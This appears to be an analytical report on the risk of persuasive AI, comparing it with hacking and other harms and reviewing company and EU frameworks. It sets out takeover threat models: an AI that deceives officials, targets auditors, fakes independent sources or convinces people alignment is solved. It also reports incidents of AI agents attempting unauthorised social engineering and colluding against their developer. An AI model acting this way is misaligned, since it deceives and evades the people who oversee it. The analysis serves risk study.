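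Linch concludes that people should do much more to prevent superhuman persuasion and counteract its effects.

A typical superhuman persuader, in Linch's sense, would be an AI clearly better than Bill Clinton at politics and Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. It wouldn't need hypnosis or a secret phrase that hijacks the mind. Linch defines persuasion broadly, so it also includes changing what people expect others to do, but it excludes crude threats and bribes.

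A catastrophe that doesn't involve an AI takeover might not require superhuman skill at persuasion. Bill Clinton could win over only one room of people at a time, but a company could run a million copies of an equally persuasive AI.

### How persuasive AI is now

Linch ranks persuasive ability in four rough tiers:

- the median human
- the median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making a sale
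- the peak human, such as Henry Kissinger at diplomacy or Donald Trump on television
- genuinely superhuman

Linch places the models of mid-2026 between professionals and the best humans in laboratory settings, but only between the median human and the median professional in the real world. One reason for the lower real-world rating is that laboratory studies mostly measure attitude change within a single text conversation, while real influence also includes maintaining relationships and building movements. Another is that the world has changed so little. If AI matched professionals at much of their work, salespeople and marketers would probably have adopted it as eagerly as software engineers have, but as far as Linch can tell, they use it about as much as other office workers do.

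That is a fairly weak reason for a low rating, because a company may hold back for fear of embarrassment or lawsuits, however good the technology is. Linch also expects most researchers in the field would rate current AI higher. They have reason to, since Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual layperson or debater who was more persuasive than the AI was on average.

Experiments may also underestimate what models can do, because researchers have to follow ethical rules. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView-style arguments. Contractors hired by OpenAI rated the model's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human users, while the covert Zurich accounts reached about the 98th. The tests measured different things, and the Zurich accounts' invented experiences may explain part of the gap. Linch replies that the unethical test is more realistic, because an AI attempting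 a takeover would lie too.

Few would dispute that AI can influence people at least as well as an ordinary person can in some settings. But the good evidence concerns short written arguments, and the rest of Linch's case depends on influence in the broad sense. Linch bases the rating for broad influence on an overall impression of how little has happened so far.

### Room to go beyond the best humans

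When AI was held to human speed and length, it only tied with coached debaters, so much of its advantage seems to come from how much it can say. People will only read so much in ten minutes, so larger gains would probably have to come from abilities that short experiments do not test.

An AI could combine the talents of many persuaders. A preacher, a union organiser and a car dealer win over different people, and one system could imitate all three. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten persuaders has an independent 10% chance of winning over any given person. An AI that could use whichever approach worked would succeed with

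1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

of people, without being better than the right human in any single case. The calculation assumes that different people need very different approaches and that the AI can find the right one. Short political chats give little support for this, since telling a chatbot about the participant hardly made it more persuasive.

AI's persuasive power may have more room to grow in relationships that last for months. *Artificial Influence* suggested in 2023 that increasingly human-like systems would become more persuasive this way. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Gausen (2025) describes long-term studies in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Systems that sought a relationship only moderately produced the strongest attachment. Attached users keep listening, but they don't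 necessarily agree, just as many people ignore the political opinions of a spouse they love.

Many AI agents working together could make one claim appear to have independent support. A post on the forum LessWrong, *powerful misaligned ais may be extremely persuasive*, describes a hypothetical politician whose AI tries to turn them against a loyal adviser. The AI raises suspicions about the adviser and also shapes a think-tank report, emails from constituents and a remark by the chief of staff. When the politician asks for counterarguments, the AI gives the weakest ones it can find.

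Suppose the politician starts out 10% sure that the adviser is disloyal, or odds of 1 to 9, and that each apparently independent report doubles the odds. After six reports, the odds are 64 to 9, or about 88%. If the politician knew that all six came from the same AI and counted them once, the odds would be 2 to 9, or about 18%. The AI can produce the larger figure by hiding the reports' shared source, without making better arguments.

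An AI could also change what people think others believe. Linch's example is convincing a general that all the other generals support a coup. Suppose ten generals dislike the plan, but each would join if at least seven of the others did, because opposing a successful coup is dangerous. A persuader who privately tells each of them that the rest have agreed doesn't need to change their opinion of the government. If they believe it, all ten will join, making the claim true. The scheme fails if the generals talk to one another first, so an AI would need some control over their communications or very little time between the lie and the coup.

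### Possible ceilings

People may already be close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *slightly super persuasion will do*, argues that evolution has optimised the human mind much more for persuasion than for mathematics, so AI should surpass humans in mathematics long before it does in persuasion.

Training may also be an obstacle, because the success of a friendship or a political movement can take years to judge, whereas a computer can check a proof soon after a model writes it. Developers can get quick feedback from short chats, as Hackenburg's team did with its reward model, but a model trained this way learns to produce quick shifts in opinion, which mostly fade. Tadepalli treats persuasion as a rare test of whether AI's progress on tasks with checkable answers extends to "fuzzy" ones, and takes the lack of visible influence in the real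 world as a sign that it doesn't.

Listeners may also limit persuasion. In the earlier British study, Hackenburg and colleagues note that influential theories of communication imply hard limits on how far people will change their minds, but they leave open where those limits lie. Existing opinions on policy questions can evidently change. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. However, AI's lead over humans was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less).

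Simon stresses that it is hard to get people's attention. That difficulty protects the public from a stranger's text messages much better than it protects officials from an assistant they use every day. Officials are starting to use such assistants. In January 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would operate alongside Google's AI on the Pentagon's network.

A whole society can also adapt. The LessWrong post on slight superhuman persuasion recounts a friend's objection that power is mostly an efficient market, in which rivals quickly exploit or block any new way of gaining it. Unlike software, which stays vulnerable until someone repairs it, people notice strange events and push back. The post replies that Lenin, Napoleon and Hitler overcame such resistance without superhuman abilities. Even if they also needed luck, an AI could back many ambitious people at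 once and put more effort into those who did well. This reply is reasonable, but it omits that every failed attempt would also warn the AI's opponents.

Finally, AI-written messages on rival sides may cancel out, as *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) suggests. Binder describes a hopeful version for private life, in which each person has a "guardian-angel AI" that compares the offers other AIs make and negotiates for them. But two advisers can correct each other only if they have different goals and the listener hears both. The post about the politician warns that AIs with different goals might still collude, and that one AI may be unable to detect another's lies. It also predicts that officials who stop trusting AI will lose out to those who keep trusting it, because the advice will usually be so good.

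These limits on persuasion are tightest for an AI trying to win over millions of strangers and loosest for one advising a few powerful people who already trust it. An AI that is mediocre at swaying elections could therefore still endanger a government through the officials it advises.

### What persuasion would do in a takeover

An AI seeking control would at first depend on people for electricity, hardware and permission to act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists persuasion, deception and programming among the skills that would make losing control of such a system dangerous. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which collects risks from many earlier publications, includes the example of an AI that gets people to hand over resources or weapons.

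The people who check an AI would be obvious targets, since an auditor who wrongly approves a system removes an obstacle to everything it does afterwards. The leaders of AI companies would be obvious targets too, and the post on slight superhuman persuasion argues that they would be unusually easy to win over, because they tend to expect AI to turn out well and to think highly of what they helped create. One such leader could give an AI influence over software that runs almost everywhere and over the hundreds of millions of people who use the company's chatbot. An AI could also help sympathetic politicians take over a country, though the same post expects it to find quicker routes.

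It is less obvious what a persuasive AI would do with its influence if it still needed humans to keep civilisation running. One commenter on that post asked how this would differ from a chief executive persuading everyone to live by a particular set of values. Another replied that the AI would convince people that alignment, the problem of making AI do what its developers intend, was solved. It would then speed up the deployment of robots that could run civilisation without people, and then take over. The second commenter added that people would probably do much the same if alignment really had been solved, except that no takeover would follow. The public might therefore see no difference between a safe system and a very persuasive one until the takeover.

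All this assumes that a model would try to influence people without being told to. During an AISI test, a model did attempt social engineering on a real person without authorisation, according to AISI's *Incident Report* and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

### Whether a takeover would need persuasion

The post about the politician argues that AI would gain much of its influence by being useful. In its scenario, the politician ignores the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state spends $40 million on emergency repairs. After that, the politician learns to listen to the AI, which later lies about the adviser while giving a great deal of good advice. If this is the only lie among 1,000 recommendations, it lowers the AI's accuracy by just 0.1 percentage points, so no one could predict it from the AI's record.

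A commenter objected that the problem is deference and that calling it persuasion is misleading. The commenter argued that politicians have always had technical advisers with biases and agendas, and democracies have survived them. The commenter would worry only if events became too complicated for leaders to follow, even with help from advisers who disagreed with one another. The post replies that human advisers rarely influence many leaders at once, and that leaders still do most of the important thinking themselves. An AI could advise them all and also summarise the documents and conversations they would use to check its advice.

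The commenter then accepted that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to AIs as capable as the ones the post discussed, so the remaining disagreement was mostly about what to call the problem. But the name affects what people do about it. If the danger comes from deference, a company could measure its model's persuasiveness in debates, find nothing alarming, and miss that people no longer question the model's advice. Training a model to be less persuasive wouldn't help much either. Leaders would need independent ways of checking what it tells them.

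An AI that could break into computer systems, design new technology and control robots might not need to influence people at all, and persuasion might be slower than its other options. Persuasion therefore matters most while AI is capable enough to plan a takeover but still depends on people to carry it out. How long that period lasts depends on the order in which AI acquires different abilities. Sam Altman predicted in 2023 that superhuman persuasion would arrive well before superhuman general intelligence, which implies a long period.

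*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that predicting the exact path to takeover is futile, just as a chess player who is sure to lose to a computer can't predict its moves. This is a good reason not to dismiss persuasion just because one scenario sounds far-fetched, but it also makes it harder to defend Linch's claim that many of the most probable routes depend on persuasion. It is safer to claim that almost any plan that depends on people becomes easier for an AI that can influence them.

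### Temporary mistakes and lasting ones

A temporary false belief can do permanent harm if people act on it before they discover the mistake. A commenter on the post about the politician mentions a British case in which police banned Israeli fans from a football match. An AI had mistakenly invented an earlier visit by the team, and police used it as part of their evidence. By the time the truth came out and the local police chief resigned, the match was over.

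Persuasion could cause the same kind of failure on a much larger scale. Suppose governments believe for two years that a faulty method of controlling AI works. They can recover if they find the fault before making an irreversible decision that relies on the method. A persuasive AI could delay the discovery, and rapid progress in AI could bring the decision forward.

With lock-in, people have little chance of discovering the mistake, or no longer want to. One way this could happen is through persuasion that never stops. Suppose a conversation each month moves Anna's view by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. That is close to what remained a month after the first British experiment. Her total shift levels off at

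10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points

If the conversations end, about 1 point of the effect remains after three months. Judging by the longest follow-up, the effect may fade more slowly than that. Even so, a view of this kind would last only as long as somebody kept reinforcing it.

A change in values could sustain itself, because people choose their friends, their news and their children's schools partly to suit their values. Barnes feared that ideological groups would use AI to entrench their values. Linch would count such a change as harmful if better reflection would have led people to different preferences, but people who disagree about values often disagree about what good reflection involves.

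Even a well-meaning AI that reached a wrong conclusion in ethics might convince nearly everyone of it. Doctors can discover that a claim about a drug is false by testing the drug on patients, but no comparable test exists for a claim about what people owe to future generations.

Experiments on AI persuasion mostly measure opinions on single policies, so they provide almost no direct evidence for lock-in. Persuasive AI could also help people correct a shared mistake, as debunking chatbots have done with conspiracy theories. The danger is greatest if the people or systems that control the most persuasive AI benefit from the mistake or share it.

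### Timing and priorities

Linch considers persuasion one of the most important AI capabilities to worry about, and thinks many people in AI safety treat it as one item on a long list. But Linch wrote most of the article before METR, an independent evaluator, published its November 2026 assessment of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. In a note responding to this and similar news, Linch stands by much of the analysis, but now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research, and leans towards treating a pause in AI development as a higher priority.

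The revision most affects the claim about the earliest routes to takeover. If AI can do AI research without people before it can persuade better than the best human persuaders, it may soon gain other abilities that make persuasion less necessary. Persuasion would still matter while people could stop the research, because an AI trying to keep it going would have a reason to influence their decision.

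## How persuasion harms compare with other risks from AI

Linch considers persuasion one of the AI capabilities most worth worrying about, but in April 2025 OpenAI removed it from the list of dangers it tracks most closely. On the evidence available in December 2026, hacking is the more urgent danger. Persuasion is hard to rank because much of its harm would go unnoticed and because it makes several other dangers worse.

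### Five risks compared

The table sets persuasion beside four other risks from AI. The entries are rough judgements, and none of the worst cases has happened.

| Measure | Persuasion | Cyberattack | Biological misuse | Loss of control | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | A society locks in false beliefs or bad values | Power, hospital or military systems fail | A pandemic kills millions | Humans permanently lose control to AI | Mass unemployment |
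| People affected | Possibly everyone who uses a chatbot, most of them slightly | Anyone who relies on the attacked systems | Possibly everyone | Everyone | Workers in exposed jobs and their families |
| Speed | Minutes for an opinion, years for a society | Minutes to weeks | Weeks to months | Unknown | Months to years |
| Reversibility | Good for single opinions, poor for entrenched values | Usually good, except for stolen data | None for deaths | Possibly none | Partial |
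| Ease of detection | Low | Moderate | High once people fall ill | Low if the AI hides what it is doing | High, though the cause is hard to prove |
| Present evidence | Strong for short-term attitudes, thin for the rest | Strong | Mostly about what AI could help someone do | Real incidents, none catastrophic | Early and mixed |
| Defences | Warnings, refusals, audits of answers | Software repairs, monitoring, AI defenders | Refusals, checks on orders of materials, vaccines | Containment, monitoring, shutdown | Retraining, income support |

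Two recent results suggest that AI is much better at hacking than at persuasion. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The median cost with the newer model was $168. The stealth assistant that Velez and colleagues tested that summer shifted its users' views by 0.034 standard deviations in eight weeks.

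But the first result comes from a laboratory and the second from everyday use. The simulated network had no active defenders, the models had their safeguards switched off, and a set-up error gave them extra access. It is fairer to compare that test with AI chats with paid survey participants, in which AI also does very well.

Outside the laboratory, malicious use of AI is still much better documented for hacking than for persuasion. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence review published in February, found that criminals and state-linked attackers were already using AI in their operations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*. AI mostly helped them prepare attacks and was not yet carrying out whole attacks by itself. The same Report found little evidence that malicious groups were using AI for manipulation,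 or that many people online were sharing what such groups produced, according to The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026).

Biological misuse of AI could plausibly do much more harm than most AI persuasion, but there is less direct evidence of harm from it. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cites the Report's finding that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. That figure describes what someone could do with the tools and isn't evidence that anyone has caused an outbreak with one. Tens of thousands of people in experiments have changed their minds after talking to a chatbot. These changes are less serious than deaths from an outbreak would be, because most of a change in opinion fades within a year.

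Loss of control has already occurred in actual incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, a much smaller goal than seizing power. Still, a large group of AI systems acted against their developer's wishes. There is far less evidence that a chatbot would try to persuade people on its own initiative.

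Job loss resembles persuasion in being slow, widespread and hard to attribute to AI. Revelio Labs (October 2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, reported that global call-centre employment had fallen 5.3% below its peak in December 2023. The decline coincided with the spread of chatbots, but that doesn't prove chatbots caused it. People who lose a job know it, however, and governments regularly count the unemployed, whereas no government counts people who have acquired a false belief from a chatbot.

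### Why persuasion harm is hard to see and to prohibit

Suppose a slanted assistant has 50 million users who vote, and changes the vote of 1% of them. That is 500,000 votes, enough to decide many national elections. But none of those voters could show that the assistant was responsible, because people also change their minds after talking to friends or reading the news, and each has lost too little to justify a lawsuit. This makes the harm much harder to investigate than a burglary of $500,000 from one house.

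Akbulut and colleagues measured small changes in their experiments partly because low-level harm to individuals might add up to large-scale harm to society. That depends on whether the changes are in the same direction. If chatbots push people in random directions, most of the effect on an election will cancel out. The effect adds up when many people use a few models with the same slant, or when someone coordinates the messages. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* similarly suggests that the main risk may lie in the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content rather than the persuasive power of any single message.

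A company whose computers stop working calls for help, but a person harmed by AI persuasion may be happy with the result. People in the conspiracy experiments thought the misleading chatbot's arguments were stronger than the accurate one's, and people who received flattery about a quarrel thought the advice was good. If Anna believes a figure the chatbot invented and likes the chatbot, she will give it a thumbs-up. Complaints and user ratings, which help companies find many other faults, would therefore miss much of the harm.

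Her satisfaction doesn't prove that she has been harmed, because she would feel equally satisfied if the chatbot had corrected a mistake. An investigator would need to examine what it told her and how, and might still struggle to say whether a new political opinion was an injury, whereas such problems hardly ever arise with a stolen password.

The third difficulty is that people need persuasion for good purposes. A teacher uses it to explain evolution, a doctor to get a patient to take medicine, and a candidate to win votes. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, the same model was about equally good at promoting conspiracy theories and debunking them. Training the model to be less persuasive in general would probably weaken both effects.

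Hacking, like persuasion, has legitimate uses. Inside Privacy notes that restricting harmful uses without slowing work on defence can be difficult, because defenders need to find weaknesses before attackers do. But a security company can ask whether a network's owner has given permission for a test. Political argument has no equivalent check, because nobody owns the electorate or can give permission on its behalf. A government that decided which arguments a chatbot could make would also be strongly tempted to suppress its critics.

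This makes rules about method and disclosure more attractive than rules about content. A law can require a campaign's chatbot to identify itself, or forbid it from inventing a trial, without favoring one side of a debate. Such rules would not prevent some harms, including those caused by a one-sided selection of true facts.

### How persuasion aids other harms

People often classify harms from persuasion under another name. The International AI Safety Report puts scams, fraud and blackmail under criminal activity, separately from influence and manipulation (summary reproduced by barnoldlaw, 2026). According to the summary, these crimes are well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe they are is limited. Many of them work by getting someone to trust a false story, so a risk register that counts them only as fraud will understate the danger of persuasion.

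AI can increase fraud without being any better at deception than a human criminal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraudster spends 20 hours exchanging messages with each target, at a cost of $3 an hour, and that one target in 50 hands over $2,000. The cost of each success is

50 × 20 × $3 = $3,000

so the scheme loses money. If a chatbot does the same work for $1 per target, each success costs $50 and the scheme becomes very profitable. AI may also be better at it. In a summary of trials with nearly 100,000 people at the AI Security Institute, Gausen reports that AI systems beat humans at deception.

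Hackers also use persuasion when they trick an employee into revealing a password or approving a payment, which is called social engineering. A model that is poor at breaking software might still get into a company this way, and one that is good at both could target whichever was easier to exploit, the software or the employees.

Recruitment matters for biological weapons as well as for extremist politics. A group that wants to make a biological weapon usually lacks the expertise, so companies test whether their models would give an amateur enough technical help to make one. But the group could instead use a chatbot to find and befriend a disillusioned scientist who already has the skills. A test of the model's biological knowledge wouldn't detect that risk.

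Persuasion could also weaken the checks on other AI risks. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders reviews test results and recommends whether to release a model, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. If the model helps write the analysis they read, it could influence them by presenting an alarming result as a minor fault or giving a plausible reason to delay an expensive safeguard.

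To judge the danger of AI persuasion, a company has to consider how much easier it would make a cyberattack or how much less reliable it would make a safety review, as well as the deaths and damage it could cause by itself. There is little evidence that models have successfully used persuasion to aid a cyberattack or weaken a safety review.

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI once gave persuasion much more prominence than it does now. Its first Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing and releasing powerful models, listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and a model's ability to act autonomously.

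The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the first on 15 April 2025 and dropped persuasion. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI gave two main reasons for the change. First, the framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and OpenAI says persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". Second, OpenAI believes that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole.

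OpenAI's framework requires a tracked risk to meet five criteria. OpenAI didn't explain which ones persuasion fails, but the evidence suggests the following comparison with hacking.

| Criterion | Persuasion | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: there is an identifiable route to severe harm | Yes, for example through officials or safety reviewers | Yes |
| Measurable: tests can track the danger | Partly, with many human participants | Yes, mostly with automated tests |
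| Severe: the route could lead to harm above the threshold | Only through later events, such as a war or a failed safety decision | Yes, by disabling critical systems |
| Net new: people could not do it with the tools of 2021 | Partly, since propaganda is old but cheap one-to-one persuasion is new | Yes, at the speed and scale AI allows |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is immediate or nobody can prevent it from unfolding | Usually not, since most opinions fade | Often immediate |

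OpenAI therefore has a reasonable case for leaving out ordinary political persuasion. Nobody has shown that it causes harm near the threshold, and the eight-week field experiment found only a tiny effect. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company would still deal with persuasion through its rules on model behaviour, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of covert influence operations. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), suggested that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader problem for society and regulators.

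OpenAI also left persuasion off a second list, introduced at the same time, and this part of its decision is weaker. The list, called "Research Categories", is for capabilities that don't meet all five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. It includes nuclear weapons and a model's ability to underperform deliberately in safety tests. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi objected strongly that persuasion was not even on this list. The objection seems right, because another item on the list, long-range autonomy, explicitly includes successful social engineering. OpenAI therefore recognised that influence over people could contribute to severe harm, but only as part of another capability.

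OpenAI has since addressed persuasion again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published on 28 May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, along with cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It describes three tiers of increasing danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework, which still omits persuasion, remains the foundation of its own approach to the most serious risks.

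OpenAI's new document also omits some persuasion harms from its examples. Its examples of severe harm include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but a year of small changes in opinion wouldn't count as one. Its examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns directed at the public. They don't include an AI that influences a few powerful people, though that may be more dangerous.

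### Google DeepMind and the European Union

By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's removal. It did so as a "Critical Capability Level", a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, a model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and the result would be additional harm on a severe scale.

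The argument for this approach is that a company should start developing tests before the danger is obvious. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes a Google DeepMind representative as saying the company had developed new evaluations with human participants. These evaluations found that Gemini could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but didn't establish that it could cause severe harm.

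Google DeepMind also calls its manipulation level exploratory and says it may change substantially. For models that reach it, the company recommends the same protection against theft as for models that reach its levels for hacking and for biological and other weapons. It does not recommend more because it thinks manipulation would cause harm more slowly and society could defend itself. It recommends stricter security for a model that substantially accelerates AI research, and stricter still for one that can fully automate it. Someone who stole such a model might use it to develop other dangerous capabilities.

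This ranking is sensible for a campaign that needs months to influence the public. It is less convincing for an AI that deceives a minister during a crisis, when a single decision could matter and society would have no time to respond. The framework also classifies manipulation as misuse, so it doesn't directly address chatbots that reinforce a user's delusions without anyone intending it.

In formal terms, the European Union gives persuasion the highest ranking. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for makers of general-purpose AI, names four systemic risks:

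- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- cyberattack
- harmful manipulation

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that makers of the most advanced models who sign the Code must always assess all four risks. They must decide whether each risk is acceptable and reduce it if it isn't. The Code doesn't say that the four are equally likely or severe. It also goes well beyond Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans particular manipulative practices, because it requires companies to look for dangers in the model itself.

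The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Its targets can be large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". This definition covers both a slanted assistant with millions of users and an AI that influences a few officials.

The European case for including manipulation rests on a broader definition of harm than OpenAI's. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk can be damage to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, so an unfair election would count even if nobody died. The Code also asks companies to consider how many people a model reaches, how quickly a risk could materialise, whether it could trigger other risks, and how hard it would be to reverse. Persuasion rates highly on reach and on its potential to contribute to other harms, but usually lower on speed.

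Sycophancy fits less clearly, because a distortion that nobody planned is not obviously "strategic". But the Code also tells companies to look for other systemic risks, and gives threats to public mental health as an example. Job loss isn't one of the four named risks either, though the Code mentions economic security among its examples. Neither Google DeepMind's framework nor OpenAI's has a danger level for job loss. A risk's absence from these lists doesn't show that it is unimportant, since it may be one that a company can't prevent by testing a model before release.

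### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published on 3 February with the backing of more than 30 countries, reviews the evidence on AI risks. Unlike the companies' frameworks, it doesn't set out when companies should stop releasing a model. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places influence and manipulation under malicious use. It doesn't rank the risks by importance.

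The Report's cautious view of manipulation was fair at the time. The Guardian mentions a study cited in the Report in which 77% of participants mistook ChatGPT's text for human writing. This shows that AI can pass as human, but not that it can change anyone's mind. Inside Privacy adds that manipulation can be difficult to detect, which makes evidence hard to gather. A low number of known cases is therefore less reassuring for persuasion than for more visible harms such as power cuts.

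Since February, the evidence on hacking has changed much faster than the evidence on persuasion. By 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the highest danger level for cybersecurity. The AI Security Institute's results in December strengthened the case that it had. On persuasion, the main developments were that AI clearly outperformed professional canvassers in text conversations and that a stealth assistant had a very small effect. Taken together, this evidence justifies putting hacking first for now, but not dropping research on persuasion.

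### Why a threshold is harder to set than for hacking

A developer can set a clear threshold for hacking because testers can check whether an attack has worked. OpenAI's highest level for hacking, for example, includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Testers can build a copy of a network, let the model attack it, restore the network and try again. Testing persuasion can require asking people what they think or feel, then waiting six months to see whether any change lasted.

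Tests of persuasion need human participants. Gausen points out that an automated test can find persuasive arguments in a model's replies, but their effect depends on the reader, the reader's prior views and the context. Counting manipulative phrases doesn't solve this problem, because Akbulut and colleagues found that the count did not consistently predict whether manipulation succeeded. They also found that results from one country or subject did not reliably carry over to another.

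Even a simple comparison needs a large sample. Suppose a company wants an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two versions of a chatbot. If answers vary by about 20 points after allowing for people's starting attitudes, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's figures imply, the number of people it needs for each version is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 1² ≈ 6,300

where 1.96 and 0.84 reflect the usual 5% rate of false alarms and the 80% chance of detection. At the $2.39 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid, testing both versions would cost about $30,000. A large AI company can easily afford that, but recruiting 12,600 people for every update would take time. OpenAI says that it releases models more often than before and needs automated tests that can keep up.

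The company would then have to decide how many points of attitude change are dangerous. A 10-point shift on a tax proposal might be harmless, while a 2-point shift in a general's view of a coup might be disastrous. Attitude change also predicts action poorly, as the petition experiments showed. And researchers can't ethically try to persuade someone to start a war or take a dangerous medicine, so they have to infer the severe cases from much milder ones.

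Biological risk is also hard to test directly. Researchers can't let an amateur release a pathogen to see whether a chatbot helped, so OpenAI tests whether a model can help with separate stages, from having the idea to producing and releasing the agent. A company could divide persuasion in a similar way, testing whether a model can gain trust, hide its aim, maintain a false story for weeks and get someone to act. These tests would still need human volunteers, but they would reveal more than another study of whether a model can shift opinions on a topic such as tax.

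A threshold for a model also doesn't account for how people use it. A chatbot that argues openly can be far more persuasive than an assistant that persuades covertly, so a test of one would give a misleading picture of the other. Neither test would show how persuasive the model could be after giving someone daily advice for a year.

It is hard to set a danger level for AI persuasion by comparing AI with people. AI has already beaten professional canvassers at changing views and raising donations in text conversations, with no sign of a catastrophe, so "better than a professional in a short chat" is too low a threshold. Linch's standard for superhuman persuasion is higher, but nobody yet has a good test for it. An AI could also do serious damage before reaching that standard if enough people relied on it.

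OpenAI's answer is to rely more on monitoring after release, which could help with harms that depend on large numbers of users. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the Commission's AI Office also discussed, at a meeting on 17 July, how information about real-world use could add to tests done before release. But a company can monitor only the conversations on its own systems. It can catch a network of accounts writing propaganda, but it can't see whether readers believed the propaganda or what someone does with a downloaded model on a private computer.
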